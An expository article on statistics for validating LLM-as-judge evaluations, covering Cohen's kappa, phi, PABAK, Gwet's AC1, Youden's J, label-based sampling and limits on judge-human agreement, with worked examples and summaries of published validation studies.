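Kappa and phi have the same numerator, but kappa divides it by the ordinary average of *X* and *Y*, and phi divides it by their geometric mean. The ordinary average is never smaller than the geometric mean, because (√*X* − √*Y*)² can't be negative, so kappa is never further from zero than phi. In the example, *X* is 50 × 40 = 2,000 and *Y* is 50 × 60 = 3,000, so kappa is 1,000 ÷ 2,500 = 0.400 and phi is 1,000 ÷ 2,449 ≈ 0.408.

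The two coefficients are equal when *X* equals *Y*, which happens only if the judge and the human return MET at the same rate. (They are also both 0 when the verdicts are unrelated.) Otherwise the gap depends on how far the rates differ. If *R* is the judge's odds of returning MET divided by the human's odds, then

kappa ÷ phi = 2√*R* ÷ (1 + *R*).

When people return MET half the time, this ratio is 0.98 for a judge that returns it 60% of the time, 0.80 at 80% and 0.60 at 90%, so small differences in leniency barely lower it. The ratio is also 0.60 for a judge that returns MET 10% of the time, so readers can tell from it that the rates differ, but not which rater is more lenient.

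Rao and Callison-Burch describe this as a penalty that kappa applies to a judge whose MET rate differs from the human one. The penalty is relative to phi, and a difference in rates can still raise kappa relative to percent agreement. In the previous section's example of the bias problem, kappa rose from 0.394 to 0.444 as the judge became more lenient, while the number of agreements stayed at 70. Phi rose further in the same three cases, from 0.394 to 0.535.

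### Strict and lenient judges

Two imaginary judges label the same 100 answers, of which people marked 50 as MET.

| Judge | Human MET, judge MET | Human MET, judge UNMET | Human UNMET, judge MET | Human UNMET, judge UNMET | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 48 | 2 | 18 | 32 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Strict | 32 | 18 | 2 | 48 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.63 |

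The lenient judge misses 18 of the 50 violations and the strict judge misses 2, yet both have the same percent agreement, kappa and phi. These statistics are symmetric, meaning that swapping the two error counts, *b* and *c*, never changes them. The same is true of F1, a common summary of performance on one label.

Precision and recall do separate the two judges. Precision for MET is the share of the judge's MET verdicts that match the human label, and recall for MET is the share of human MET labels that the judge reproduced. The lenient judge has a precision of 73% and a recall of 96%, while the strict judge has a precision of 94% and a recall of 64%. Lee and colleagues use the recall for each of the two labels to correct a judge's average score.

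Reports of false positives and false negatives need to state which label counts as positive. Rao and Callison-Burch treat MET as positive, so a missed violation is a false positive. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, treats a violation as positive, so a missed violation is a false negative. Its Grok, Gemini and Fanar judges all missed violations more often than they flagged compliant answers, while its ChatGPT judge flagged compliant answers more often than it missed violations.

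Judges seem to be too lenient more often than too strict. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on model-written feedback about 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. *OSReward* (2026) examined judges that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall and by about two to one for the strongest judges. A few judges, including GPT-5.2, were strict.

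### Correlation over answers and over models

A correlation also depends on what the researcher averages before calculating it. Suppose several models answer the same set of prompts, and both people and a judge score every answer. An item-level correlation compares the scores of individual answers. Researchers can calculate it over all the answers at once. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) instead correlates the models' scores within each prompt and then averages the correlations, which keeps differences in prompt difficulty from raising the result. A model-level correlation first averages each model's scores over all prompts, then compares the two lists of averages.

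Model-level correlation is usually much higher than item-level correlation because averaging removes noise. Suppose each human score is the model's general quality plus a part that varies from answer to answer, and each judge score is the same general quality plus an unrelated varying part. If each varying part has nine times the variance of general quality, the item-level correlation is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.10. Averaging over 100 answers per model reduces that ratio from 9 to 0.09 and raises the correlation to 1 ÷ 1.09 = 0.92. This judge's scores rank models well but don't show which of a model's answers are better.

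*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) shows the same pattern. People and a group of judges rated 300 responses for traits such as guardedness and deference. Item-level correlations ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. When the guardedness ratings were averaged for each of the 25 models, the correlation was 0.78. The researchers deliberately chose responses with a wide spread of scores, which raises correlations, so a more typical sample would probably give lower figures.

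Item-level correlation suits a judge that will filter answers or reward a model during training, and model-level correlation suits one that will rank models. *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers should test a judge's rankings directly. The study had 48 judges score answers from 63 models to 500 prompts, then compared their rankings of the models with Chatbot Arena's. The best judge reached a tau of 0.83. Judges that did better on an item-level benchmark were not always better at ranking, partly because errors distort a ranking more when they favour particular models.

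Han and Kim's comparison with Chatbot Arena voters gives figures for both levels:

| Judge | Cohen's kappa on single verdicts | Kendall's tau on the ranking of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

On 22 of the 23 pairs of models with a clear human preference, 25 verdicts from Flash-Lite or Haiku reliably picked the model that voters preferred. On eight pairs, it took 50 or more human votes to do the same. But averaging removes only random errors. GPT-6 Luna did not reliably pick the voters' choice on 16 of the 23 pairs at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may partly explain its poor result.

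A high model-level correlation can also hide a large error about one model. In *FindLink* (2026), which tests how well models assess connections between scientific findings, the correlation between human and judge averages over 12 models was 0.96, yet people gave Hunyuan-7B 3.48 out of 5 and the judge gave it 2.25. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) found that judges that compare every model to a single reference model ranked models well only within certain ranges of ability, even when the overall correlation was high. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reporting agreement on individual labels as well as on rankings, partly so that the judge doesn't hold back future systems that differ from those in the validation.

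### Several statistics on one judge: BenGER

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used several of these statistics together. In this benchmark, models write full solutions to German law exam cases. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compares each solution with a reference solution and awards up to 100 points on ten criteria. A solution passes with 50 points, which corresponds to 4 on the German scale from 0 to 18.

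The validation used 45 solutions to 15 cases. For each case, one solution came from a person working without AI, one from a person with AI help and one from a model. Three reviewers graded each solution by the same criteria without knowing its origin, and the researchers compared the judge's grades with the reviewers' average.

| Statistic | 30 solutions by people | 15 solutions by models |
|---|---|---|
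| Pearson's *r* | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Average difference, judge minus reviewers | 0.0 points | −0.5 points |
| Mean absolute error | 10.8 points | 13.1 points |
| Cohen's kappa on pass or fail | 0.60 | 0.40 |

For the solutions by people, the correlation shows that better work generally received higher scores, and the average difference shows that the judge was neither strict nor lenient overall. Its mean absolute error was still about 11 points from the reviewers' average, or 2.7 points on the German scale. Kappa measures agreement on the decision that matters most to a student, which a high correlation doesn't guarantee. The reviewers also disagreed with each other, and their highest and lowest scores for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average. This gap isn't directly comparable to the judge's error, because the range of three scores is naturally wider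 than one score's distance from their mean.

The paper's abstract gives only the figures for solutions by people, 0.76 and 0.60. Both are lower for solutions by models, and the benchmark's rankings depend on how well the judge grades those. Noisier human grades don't seem to be the reason, since the reviewers were no less consistent on the models' solutions. Their intraclass correlation, which counts a constant difference in strictness as disagreement, was 0.69 for a single reviewer on those solutions and 0.63 on all 45. With only 15 solutions by models, however, the drop could be partly chance. In a separate test of whether the judge could replace a reviewer, it passed on the solutions by people and failed on those by models.

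Nagl and colleagues then had five more judges grade the 12 models' solutions to the same cases.

| Judge | Average difference from reviewers, solutions by models | Rank correlation with GPT-5.4-mini's ranking | Pass rate | Pass rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.5 | n/a | 62% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.4 | 0.97 | 58% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +5.8 | 0.94 | 59% | 53% |
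| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +6.9 | 0.95 | 71% | 58% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +16.7 | 0.92 | 88% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +18.2 | 0.92 | 74% | 46% |

As with the three judges in *ComplexIF*, the choice of judge barely affected the ranking, but the share of solutions that passed ranged from 58% to 88% across judges.

The correction subtracts from each judge's scores their average difference from the human reviewers' scores. It brings Qwen's pass rate close to the others, but lowers Gemini's from 74% to 46%, well below GPT-5.4-mini's 62%. Gemini's leniency varied with the model whose solutions it was judging. It scored GPT-5.4's solutions 17 points higher than GPT-5.4-mini did, but the two judges gave Llama 4's solutions almost the same score.

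## Why rare labels lower kappa, and the proposed replacements

In many validations, most answers comply with the instruction, so violations are the rare label. Cohen's kappa can be low even when the judge and the human annotators agree on nine answers in ten. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described this as one of kappa's two paradoxes in their clinical epidemiology paper *High agreement but low Kappa*. The other is the bias problem discussed earlier, in which kappa rises as the two raters' verdict rates move apart.

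Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of violations and 90% of compliant answers. The table shows this judge's results on 1,000 answers when only the share of violations changes. An alarm is a verdict of UNMET.

| Violations among the answers | Violations caught | Compliant answers rejected | Agreement | Chance agreement | Cohen's kappa | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 90% |
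| 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 90% | 64% | 0.72 | 69% |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 90% | 76% | 0.59 | 50% |
| 5% | 45 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 90% | 82% | 0.43 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 90% | 88% | 0.14 | 8% |

With 5% violations, people label 5% of answers UNMET and the judge labels 14% UNMET. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.14 + 0.95 × 0.86 = 0.824, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.824) ÷ (1 − 0.824) = 0.43. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement falls from "substantial" in the first row to "slight" in the last, although the judge's two error rates are the same in every row.

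Kappa values are therefore hard to compare across benchmarks where violations aren't equally common. In *The Problem with Kappa*, Powers (2012) warns that error rates, precision, recall and similar measures also can't be used to compare systems meaningfully unless researchers control for prevalence and for how often each system returns each label.

### What the fall in kappa measures

The last column of the table shows that the fall in kappa partly reflects a real problem with the judge's alarms. When violations are rare, there are many more answers the judge can flag wrongly than answers it can flag correctly. At 5% violations, the judge raises 140 alarms, but only 45 are correct. A developer who sent every alarm to a human reviewer would find that about two in three were false. Using the judge to estimate how often the model breaks instructions would give 14% instead of 5%.

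A rare label does not by itself make kappa low. Rao and Callison-Burch give an example in which ten of 100 items carry the rare label. The judge finds five of the ten and raises no false alarms, so agreement is 95% and kappa is 0.64. The 90/90 judge has a kappa of 0.59 at the same prevalence, even though it finds 90% of the rare items. Its kappa is lower because of its 10% false-alarm rate, which reduces kappa only a little on a balanced sample but a lot when one label is rare. When 5% of items are violations, a judge that catches 90% of them needs a false-alarm rate of about 1.7% to reach a kappa of 0.80.

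Kappa depends on both the judge's error rates and how common each label is in the sample, as its critics rightly point out. The usefulness of a judge's flags also depends on both. The proposed replacements remove the effect of prevalence in different ways, and some of them can stay high even when many of the flags are false alarms.

### PABAK and AC1

Byrt, Bishop and Carlin proposed prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, in 1993. *Kappa Variations*, a page of statistical notes, sets out their approach. It separates two influences on kappa when there are two labels:

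bias index = judge's UNMET rate − human's UNMET rate

prevalence index = share of items both called MET − share both called UNMET

Kappa then follows from these two numbers and PABAK:

kappa = (PABAK − prevalence index² + bias index²) ÷ (1 − prevalence index² + bias index²)

For the 90/90 judge at 5% violations, the bias index is 0.14 − 0.05 = 0.09 and the prevalence index is 0.855 − 0.045 = 0.81. Setting both to zero leaves

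PABAK = 2 × agreement − 1 = 0.80,

which is the judge's kappa on a balanced sample. With *k* labels the formula becomes (agreement − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*).

PABAK depends only on percent agreement and the number of labels. It therefore ranks judges on the same items in the same order as percent agreement, and has the same weakness. When 5% of answers are violations, a judge that never reports one agrees with people on 95% of answers and has a PABAK of 0.90. PABAK is the kappa you get after replacing the two agreement counts with their average and the two disagreement counts with theirs. In a set of 1,000 answers, a judge that found none of 50 violations therefore gets the same score as one that found 475 of 500 and wrongly flagged 25 other answers.

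Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced AC1 as a more stable alternative to kappa and Scott's pi. The idea is that raters guess only on some items, and that only guesses can produce chance agreement. If *q* is the average of the two raters' UNMET rates, Gwet estimates the share of guessed items as 4*q*(1 − *q*). Guesses between two labels match half of the time, so

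chance agreement = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

AC1 uses this figure in the same formula as kappa. For the 90/90 judge at 5% violations, *q* is 0.095, chance agreement is 0.172 and AC1 is 0.88. For the judge that never reports a violation, *q* is 0.025, chance agreement is 0.049 and AC1 is 0.95.

AC1 defines chance agreement as 2*q*(1 − *q*), which in Scott's pi is the *disagreement* expected by chance. As labels become more lopsided, chance agreement approaches 1 in Scott's pi and 0 in AC1. AC1 therefore also depends on prevalence, but in the opposite direction. The 90/90 judge scores 0.80 on a balanced sample and 0.88 when 5% of answers are violations.

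Gwet's assumption may suit two trained people who examine each item and usually find nothing wrong. Their labels are lopsided because most items have no faults, so it is reasonable to assume they rarely guess. The assumption is much less safe for an untested judge, which may return MET by default.

Real labels show how this can mislead. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small models check whether a medical chatbot's answers suggested laboratory tests or a specialist, which few of them did. Llama and OLMo agreed on 97.58% of answers with a kappa of 0.000, and OLMo and Qwen agreed on 96.24% with a kappa of 0.375. PABAK would put the first pair ahead, by 0.95 to 0.92. Yet only the second pair showed any sign of finding the same answers. (There were no human labels, so neither figure shows which model was right.)

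### Balanced accuracy and Youden's J

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the violations that the judge catches and the compliant answers that it accepts. Youden's J, which William Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests, puts the same information on a different scale:

J = share of violations caught + share of compliant answers accepted − 1

J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

The 90/90 judge has a balanced accuracy of 0.90 and a J of 0.80 at any prevalence. A judge that never reports a violation catches no violations and accepts every compliant answer, so its J is 0. The next table compares the two judges when 5% of answers are violations.

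| Judge | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Balanced accuracy | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 90% of each kind | 90% | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Never reports a violation | 95% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |

PABAK and AC1 are both higher for the judge that detects nothing. Kappa and J are both 0 for that judge, but their values for the other judge differ. J is the same on a balanced and a lopsided sample, but it doesn't show that two thirds of the other judge's alarms are false.

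*Balanced Accuracy* recommends J for choosing a judge that will compare how often different models misbehave. The reason is a simple equation:

measured violation rate = false-alarm rate + J × true violation rate

The 90/90 judge measures a rate of 14% for a model whose true rate is 5%, and 18% for one whose true rate is 10%. Both figures are too high, but the judge still measures four points of the five-point gap between the models. J is the ratio of the measured gap to the true gap, here 0.8. A judge with a J of 0 would measure the same rate for every model.

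The paper also objects that kappa is affected by prevalence and that it measures consistency between two raters, whereas a judge needs to match the truth. It argues that correcting for chance is irrelevant when researchers know the truth. That argument depends on the human labels being correct, and they can be wrong. The paper also overlooks that J itself corrects for chance, since any judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the human labels gets 0.

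One example in the paper has two judges checking 1,000 answers, of which 83 are violations. The counts give the following results.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Compliant answers rejected, of 917 | 133 | 69 |
| Alarms that are correct | 32% | 41% |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| PABAK | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| AC1 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

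*Balanced Accuracy* treats A as the correct choice, and J also favours A, but the other three coefficients favour B. Judge A catches 16 more violations than B and raises 64 more false alarms. A is therefore better if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, and worse if it is less than four times as bad. J weights a missed violation as heavily as about 11 false alarms, because there are 917 compliant answers and 83 violations. Percent agreement weights the two errors equally. Neither weighting is based on how much each error matters to a particular developer.

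Even for comparing models, a higher J isn't always better, because false alarms add random variation to the measured rates. Suppose two models violate instructions in 5% and 10% of answers, and each judge checks 1,000 answers from each model. On average, judge A would show a gap of 3.1 points and judge B a gap of 2.5 points. But A's results vary more, so both gaps are about 1.7 times their standard error, and the two judges are about equally good at detecting the difference.

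In the paper's second example, 200 of 1,000 answers are violations. One judge catches 50 of them and raises 20 false alarms, and the other catches 40 and raises none. J is higher for the first judge, at 0.225 compared with 0.20. However, the first judge would need about 29% more answers than the second to be equally reliable at telling a model with 20% violations from one with 25%.

The paper also reports a simulation of 100,000 cases, each with three judges and five models. Choosing the judge by balanced accuracy picked the one that ranked the models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for percent agreement and 61.7% for F1. When violations were very rare, the loss from relying on percent agreement more than doubled. This is good evidence for preferring balanced accuracy to percent agreement, but the simulation didn't include kappa. It also drew each judge's two error rates at random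 from 0 to 100%, so half of the judges were worse than guessing. Developers usually choose between judges that are much more similar.

The paper acknowledges that the argument for J also requires a judge to make errors at the same rate on every model's answers. Fiedler's biology questions showed that these rates can differ.

### Three published cases

Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, used PABAK as their main statistic for validating a language-model judge. Their simulator has a language model play a witness so that lawyers can practise questioning. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the witness's behaviour, and the researchers labelled some of the same responses. They counted a PABAK of 0.70 or more as strong agreement. Between 0.60 and 0.69, they used the judge's labels only if another chance-corrected statistic supported them, and below 0.60 they didn't rely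 on the labels as quantitative evidence.

These thresholds excluded some poor labels, such as whether a talkative witness stayed focused, which had a PABAK of 0.16. But two tests that both passed as strong have very different kappa values.

| Test of the simulated witness | Responses checked | Agreement | PABAK | AC1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to take full personal blame and stays in character | 48 | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0 |
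| Resists a series of leading questions, but not at once | 52 | 96.2% | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

In the first test, people marked six of the 48 responses as failures and the judge passed all 48. In the second, the published figures imply that people and the judge agreed on seven failures and disagreed on two responses. Kappa distinguishes a judge that found no failures from one that found most of them.

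Vetticaden and colleagues reread the six disputed responses and concluded that the judge had followed the written rule, so the human labels may have been wrong. Even if they were, the judge marked no response in the sample as a failure, so the sample can't show whether it would detect a real one. This uncertainty affects the main result, in which the judge passed 297 of 300 witnesses (99%) on this test, while people passed 87.5% of the responses they checked.

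The same test shows how merging categories can create a rare label. The judge first sorted the witness's responses into five types, and its PABAK was 0.31. The researchers then merged four of the types, leaving only "full admission" and "everything else", and PABAK rose to 0.84. The two-category version fits their question better, but a judge could reach a similar score by never reporting a full admission.

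Kappa can also be uninformative when raters agree closely. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract legal issues from Italian tax-court decisions, and two tax-law experts rated the output from 1 to 5. This measures agreement between people and doesn't validate a judge, but the statistics behave the same way. When rating the form of 28 summaries, the experts gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11.

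The experts' average scores, 4.86 and 4.93, explain this. One expert gave four 4s and the other gave two, with 5s for everything else, and no summary got a 4 from both. Chance agreement was 81%, slightly more than the observed 79%. If both experts had given a 4 to just one of the summaries they both rated 5, kappa would have been 0.13. Because one item can change kappa this much, we can learn little about these experts from it, and Piccioli and colleagues were right not to conclude that the experts disagreed.

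They relied instead on Gwet's AC2, which was 0.98. AC2 is a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses. That figure is too generous as a measure of whether the experts could tell better summaries from worse ones, because quadratic weights hardly penalise a one-point difference. If one expert had rated every summary 4 and the other had rated every summary 5, AC2 would still have been 0.88. The data support the weaker conclusion that both experts thought the summaries were very good.

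Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) report raw agreement next to Krippendorff's alpha throughout *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. Six judges answered yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's responses to 300 requests for decisions or for advice in fields such as finance, and to 56 requests concerning violence, crime and similar harms. The researchers collected no human labels, so the results for the English responses show only whether the judges agreed with each other.

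| Question to the judges | Requests | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot refuse? | 300 on advice and decisions | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| Did the chatbot refuse? | 56 on violence and crime | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is the response safe? | 300 on advice and decisions | 73.8% | −0.04 |
| Is the response safe? | 56 on violence and crime | 92.0% | 0.60 |

Raw agreement on refusals is higher for requests for advice (99.8%), but alpha is much higher for requests about violence. The chatbot almost never refused requests for advice, so nearly all of the agreement there came from judges answering "no". It refused requests about violence often enough to test whether the judges recognised the same refusals.

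Raw agreement helps to separate the causes of the two low alphas for advice. The alpha of 0.40, where raw agreement was 99.8%, depends on a handful of responses. The other low alpha, where raw agreement was 73.8%, reflects a real dispute about safety. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a chatbot shouldn't give advice of this kind, while the other judges were more lenient. Dismissing every low alpha as a paradox would have hidden that dispute.

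The study also tested whether each judge gave the same verdict when a response was paraphrased or translated. Gemma's verdicts on refusal matched 99.89% of the time across translations, but alpha was 0.00. Across paraphrases, they matched 99.68% of the time and alpha was 0.82. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute the more stable values for paraphrases to a better balance of labels. GPT-4o-mini gave every piece of advice the same safety verdict in every language, so alpha was undefined.

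### Choosing a statistic

If a developer will act on individual alarms, the most useful figures are the share of violations caught and the share of alarms that are correct. Kappa computed on the natural mix of answers reasonably summarizes performance on that mix, because it falls when false alarms outnumber real violations. J is better for comparing a judge's results on two benchmarks with different shares of violations. It also suits comparisons between models if researchers also report the false-alarm rate and check whether the judge's errors depend on the model.

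Like percent agreement, PABAK measures how often the judge returned the human label. AC1 can describe the agreement between two careful people who rate items that are nearly all good. Neither statistic can show that a judge detects a rare label, so anyone who reports them should also state how many of the items with that label the judge found.

Pooling criteria that differ greatly in difficulty can distort any agreement statistic. Suppose 100 answers are checked against an easy requirement that 95 of them meet and a hard one that only five meet. A judge that always returns MET for the first and UNMET for the second has a kappa and a J of 0 on each. The pooled 200 verdicts contain 95 agreements on MET, 95 on UNMET, five wrong METs and five wrong UNMETs. Kappa and J are then both 0.90, even though the judge's verdicts depend only on the requirement and not on the answer. Rao and Callison-Burch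 recommend reporting both the pooled value and the average of the values for each criterion when a judge checks more than a handful of criteria.

### Sampling by label

A random sample may contain too few violations for any of these statistics to be reliable. If 5% of answers are violations, 200 random answers contain about ten, so each one the judge misses lowers the measured share of violations caught by about ten points. A sample of 100 violations and 100 compliant answers measures that share much more precisely, but it measures the false-alarm rate somewhat less precisely because it has 100 compliant answers instead of about 190.

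Such a sample is hard to build, because nobody knows which answers are violations until people have labelled them. Finding 100 violations at a prevalence of 5% takes about 2,000 human labels. *Balanced Accuracy* points out that throwing away the surplus compliant answers wastes expensive labels, and that adding extra violations makes the sample less like the answers the judge will grade in use.

Results on a balanced sample also don't carry over directly to the natural mix. Researchers can calculate the share of alarms that will be correct in use from the judge's error rates and the prevalence of violations:

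share of alarms correct = (share caught × prevalence) ÷ (share caught × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

This requires estimating prevalence from a sample that researchers didn't balance. It also assumes that violations in the balanced sample are as hard to spot as ordinary ones.

A cheaper method is to sample by the judge's verdict, for example by having people label 100 of its alarms and 100 of the answers it passed. This directly measures the share of alarms that are correct, but it distorts the two error rates unless researchers reweight the results. At 5% violations, the 100 alarms from the 90/90 judge would include about 32 violations and 68 compliant answers, and the 100 passes would include at most one or two violations. Without reweighting, the judge would appear to catch about 98% of violations and accept only 59% of compliant answers.

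Reweighting corrects the bias but leaves the number of misses very uncertain. If the judge flagged 140 answers and passed 860, and people labelled 100 of the passes, each labelled pass stands for 8.6 answers. The estimated share of violations caught would be 100% if people found no violations among those 100 passes, and 84% if they found one. Narrowing that range takes more human labels on answers the judge passed.

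## How disagreement among people limits a judge's score

The examples in the last section mostly treated the human labels as correct. But when people disagree about an answer, no judge can match all of them, which limits the score of even a judge that never makes a mistake.

### The highest possible agreement with people

This limit exists whether or not an answer has a correct label. Suppose that a share *p* of people would label an answer MET and the rest would label it UNMET. A judge that returns MET matches a randomly chosen person with probability *p*, and a judge that returns UNMET does so with probability 1 − *p*. The best verdict is the more popular one, so over a set of answers

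highest possible agreement = average of the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*.

Two randomly chosen people agree if both say MET or both say UNMET, so

human-human agreement = average of *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

| People who label the answer MET | Best possible judge matches a person | Two people match each other |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
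| 100% | 100% | 100% |

The best possible judge always gives the verdict most people would give, which individual people sometimes don't. A judge can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other, so human-human agreement is a useful reference point for a judge's score but not its upper limit.

Agreement between humans is not a ceiling on a model's agreement with them, though many researchers have treated it as one. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the idea with a simulation. Two annotators labelled items at random, with probabilities that depended on one feature of each item, and a simple model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The model's kappa with the annotators averaged about 0.35, while the annotators' kappa with each other was only 0.16. The model did better because it always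 chose the likelier label. It could keep this advantage when the annotators had different standards, but not when they relied heavily on information that the model lacked. Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems that beat human-human agreement, and warn that developers who believe in the ceiling may stop improving a model too early.

Two sets of answers can have the same human-human agreement but different limits on a judge's score. Suppose people are unanimous about 70 of 100 answers and evenly split on the other 30. Human-human agreement and the limit are both 85%. If people are instead unanimous about 60 answers and split 75 to 25 on the other 40, human-human agreement is still 85%, but the limit is 90%.

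For any number of labels, the limit on a judge's score lies between human-human agreement and its square root. If a share *m* of people give an item its most popular label, two people both give that label with probability *m*². Human-human agreement on that item is therefore at least *m*², so *m* can't exceed the square root of that agreement. Pairs of annotators in *EUDAIMONIA* agreed in 88.9% of comparisons, so the limit for a judge was between about 89% and 94%. The benchmark's judge scored 86.7%, which left little room for improvement on this measure.

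The limit is hard to estimate when only a few people label each item. If three people label answers by tossing a coin, the true limit is 50%. But they will all agree on a quarter of the answers by luck and split two to one on the rest, so the average majority share is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.67 = 75%, which overstates the limit. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) compared several ways of correcting for this, using texts with about 3.4 emotion labellers each. With seven categories, the estimated limit ranged from 61% to 74% depending on the method, so the same classifier could look close to the limit or far from it.

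### When every answer has a correct label

Suppose that every answer has a correct label, that half of the answers are MET, and that each person independently mislabels 10% of all answers. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so their kappa is 0.64. A perfect judge agrees with a person 90% of the time, so its kappa with that person is 0.80.

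A perfect judge's kappa with a person is the square root of the kappa between two people. With balanced labels, a rater's kappa with the correct labels is 1 − 2 × error rate, which is 0.80 for a person who mislabels 10% of items and 1 for a perfect judge. If errors are independent, the kappa between two raters is the product of their kappas with the correct labels. It is therefore 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 for two people and 1 × 0.80 = 0.80 for a perfect judge and a person.

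Pooling several people's labels raises the limit on a judge's score. If three people each mislabel 10% of items independently, their majority vote is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

| Label used to check the judge | Accuracy of that label | Kappa of a perfect judge | Kappa of a judge as accurate as one person |
|---|---|---|---|
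| One person's | 90% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Majority of three people | 97.2% | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Majority of five people | 99.1% | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Correct label | 100% | 1 | 0.80 |

The last column shows how a judge can appear better than people when it isn't. A researcher might report a kappa of 0.76 between the judge and the majority of three people, and 0.64 between two people, even though the judge makes exactly as many errors as a person. A judge that mislabelled 16% of answers would make 60% more errors than a person but still score 0.64 against the majority, which could be mistaken for human-level performance.

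The limits are lower when one label is rare. If 5% of answers are violations and each person still mislabels 10% of violations and 10% of the other answers, the kappa between two people falls to 0.25. A perfect judge scores only 0.43 against one person and 0.76 against a majority of three. The square-root rule still holds for phi but no longer holds for kappa, since the square root of 0.25 is 0.50 rather than 0.43.

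The 90/90 judge in the last section also scored 0.43 at the same prevalence, although there the judge made the errors and here the people do. Kappa treats the two raters symmetrically, so it is the same in both cases.

### Comparing people with the same pooled label

Published validations show how much a pooled label can raise a judge's score. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people and a judge rated 168 images. The judge's weighted kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 with each person but 0.73 with their majority label, higher than the kappa between any two people. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), an automated rater of scientific figures came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, whereas two people came within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. *SciFigQual-Bench* warns that the first figure is not evidence of superhuman performance,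 because the automated rater was compared with an average and the people were compared with individual ratings.

A matched human baseline removes most of this difference. To compute it, the researcher leaves out one person, measures how well that person agrees with the pooled labels of the others, and repeats this for each person. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reports this baseline for existing ratings by six people of how well 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on their changes to code) explained the reason for a change. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.69 among the six people but 0.78 between a held-out person and the median of the other five. GPT-4 scored 0.75 against the pooled label, which is higher than the agreement among the six people but slightly lower than the held-out baseline.

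The effect was larger when nine students rated the readability of 124 code snippets. Alpha was 0.23 among the students and 0.40 between a held-out student and the median of the other eight. Pooling helps most when individual ratings are noisy, which is also when people agree least.

### Reliability and Spearman's correction

The same square root limits correlations. Suppose each human score is the answer's real quality plus random noise. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from real quality:

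reliability = variance of real quality ÷ (variance of real quality + variance of noise)

If two groups of people rate the same answers with independent noise, the correlation between their scores equals the reliability. A perfect judge has no noise of its own, so its correlation with the human scores is higher:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the human scores).

Charles Spearman published a more general rule in 1904, which also allows for noise in the judge's scores:

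observed correlation = correlation without noise × √(human reliability × judge reliability)

Dividing an observed correlation by the square root estimates what the correlation would be without noise. This is known as Spearman's correction for attenuation.

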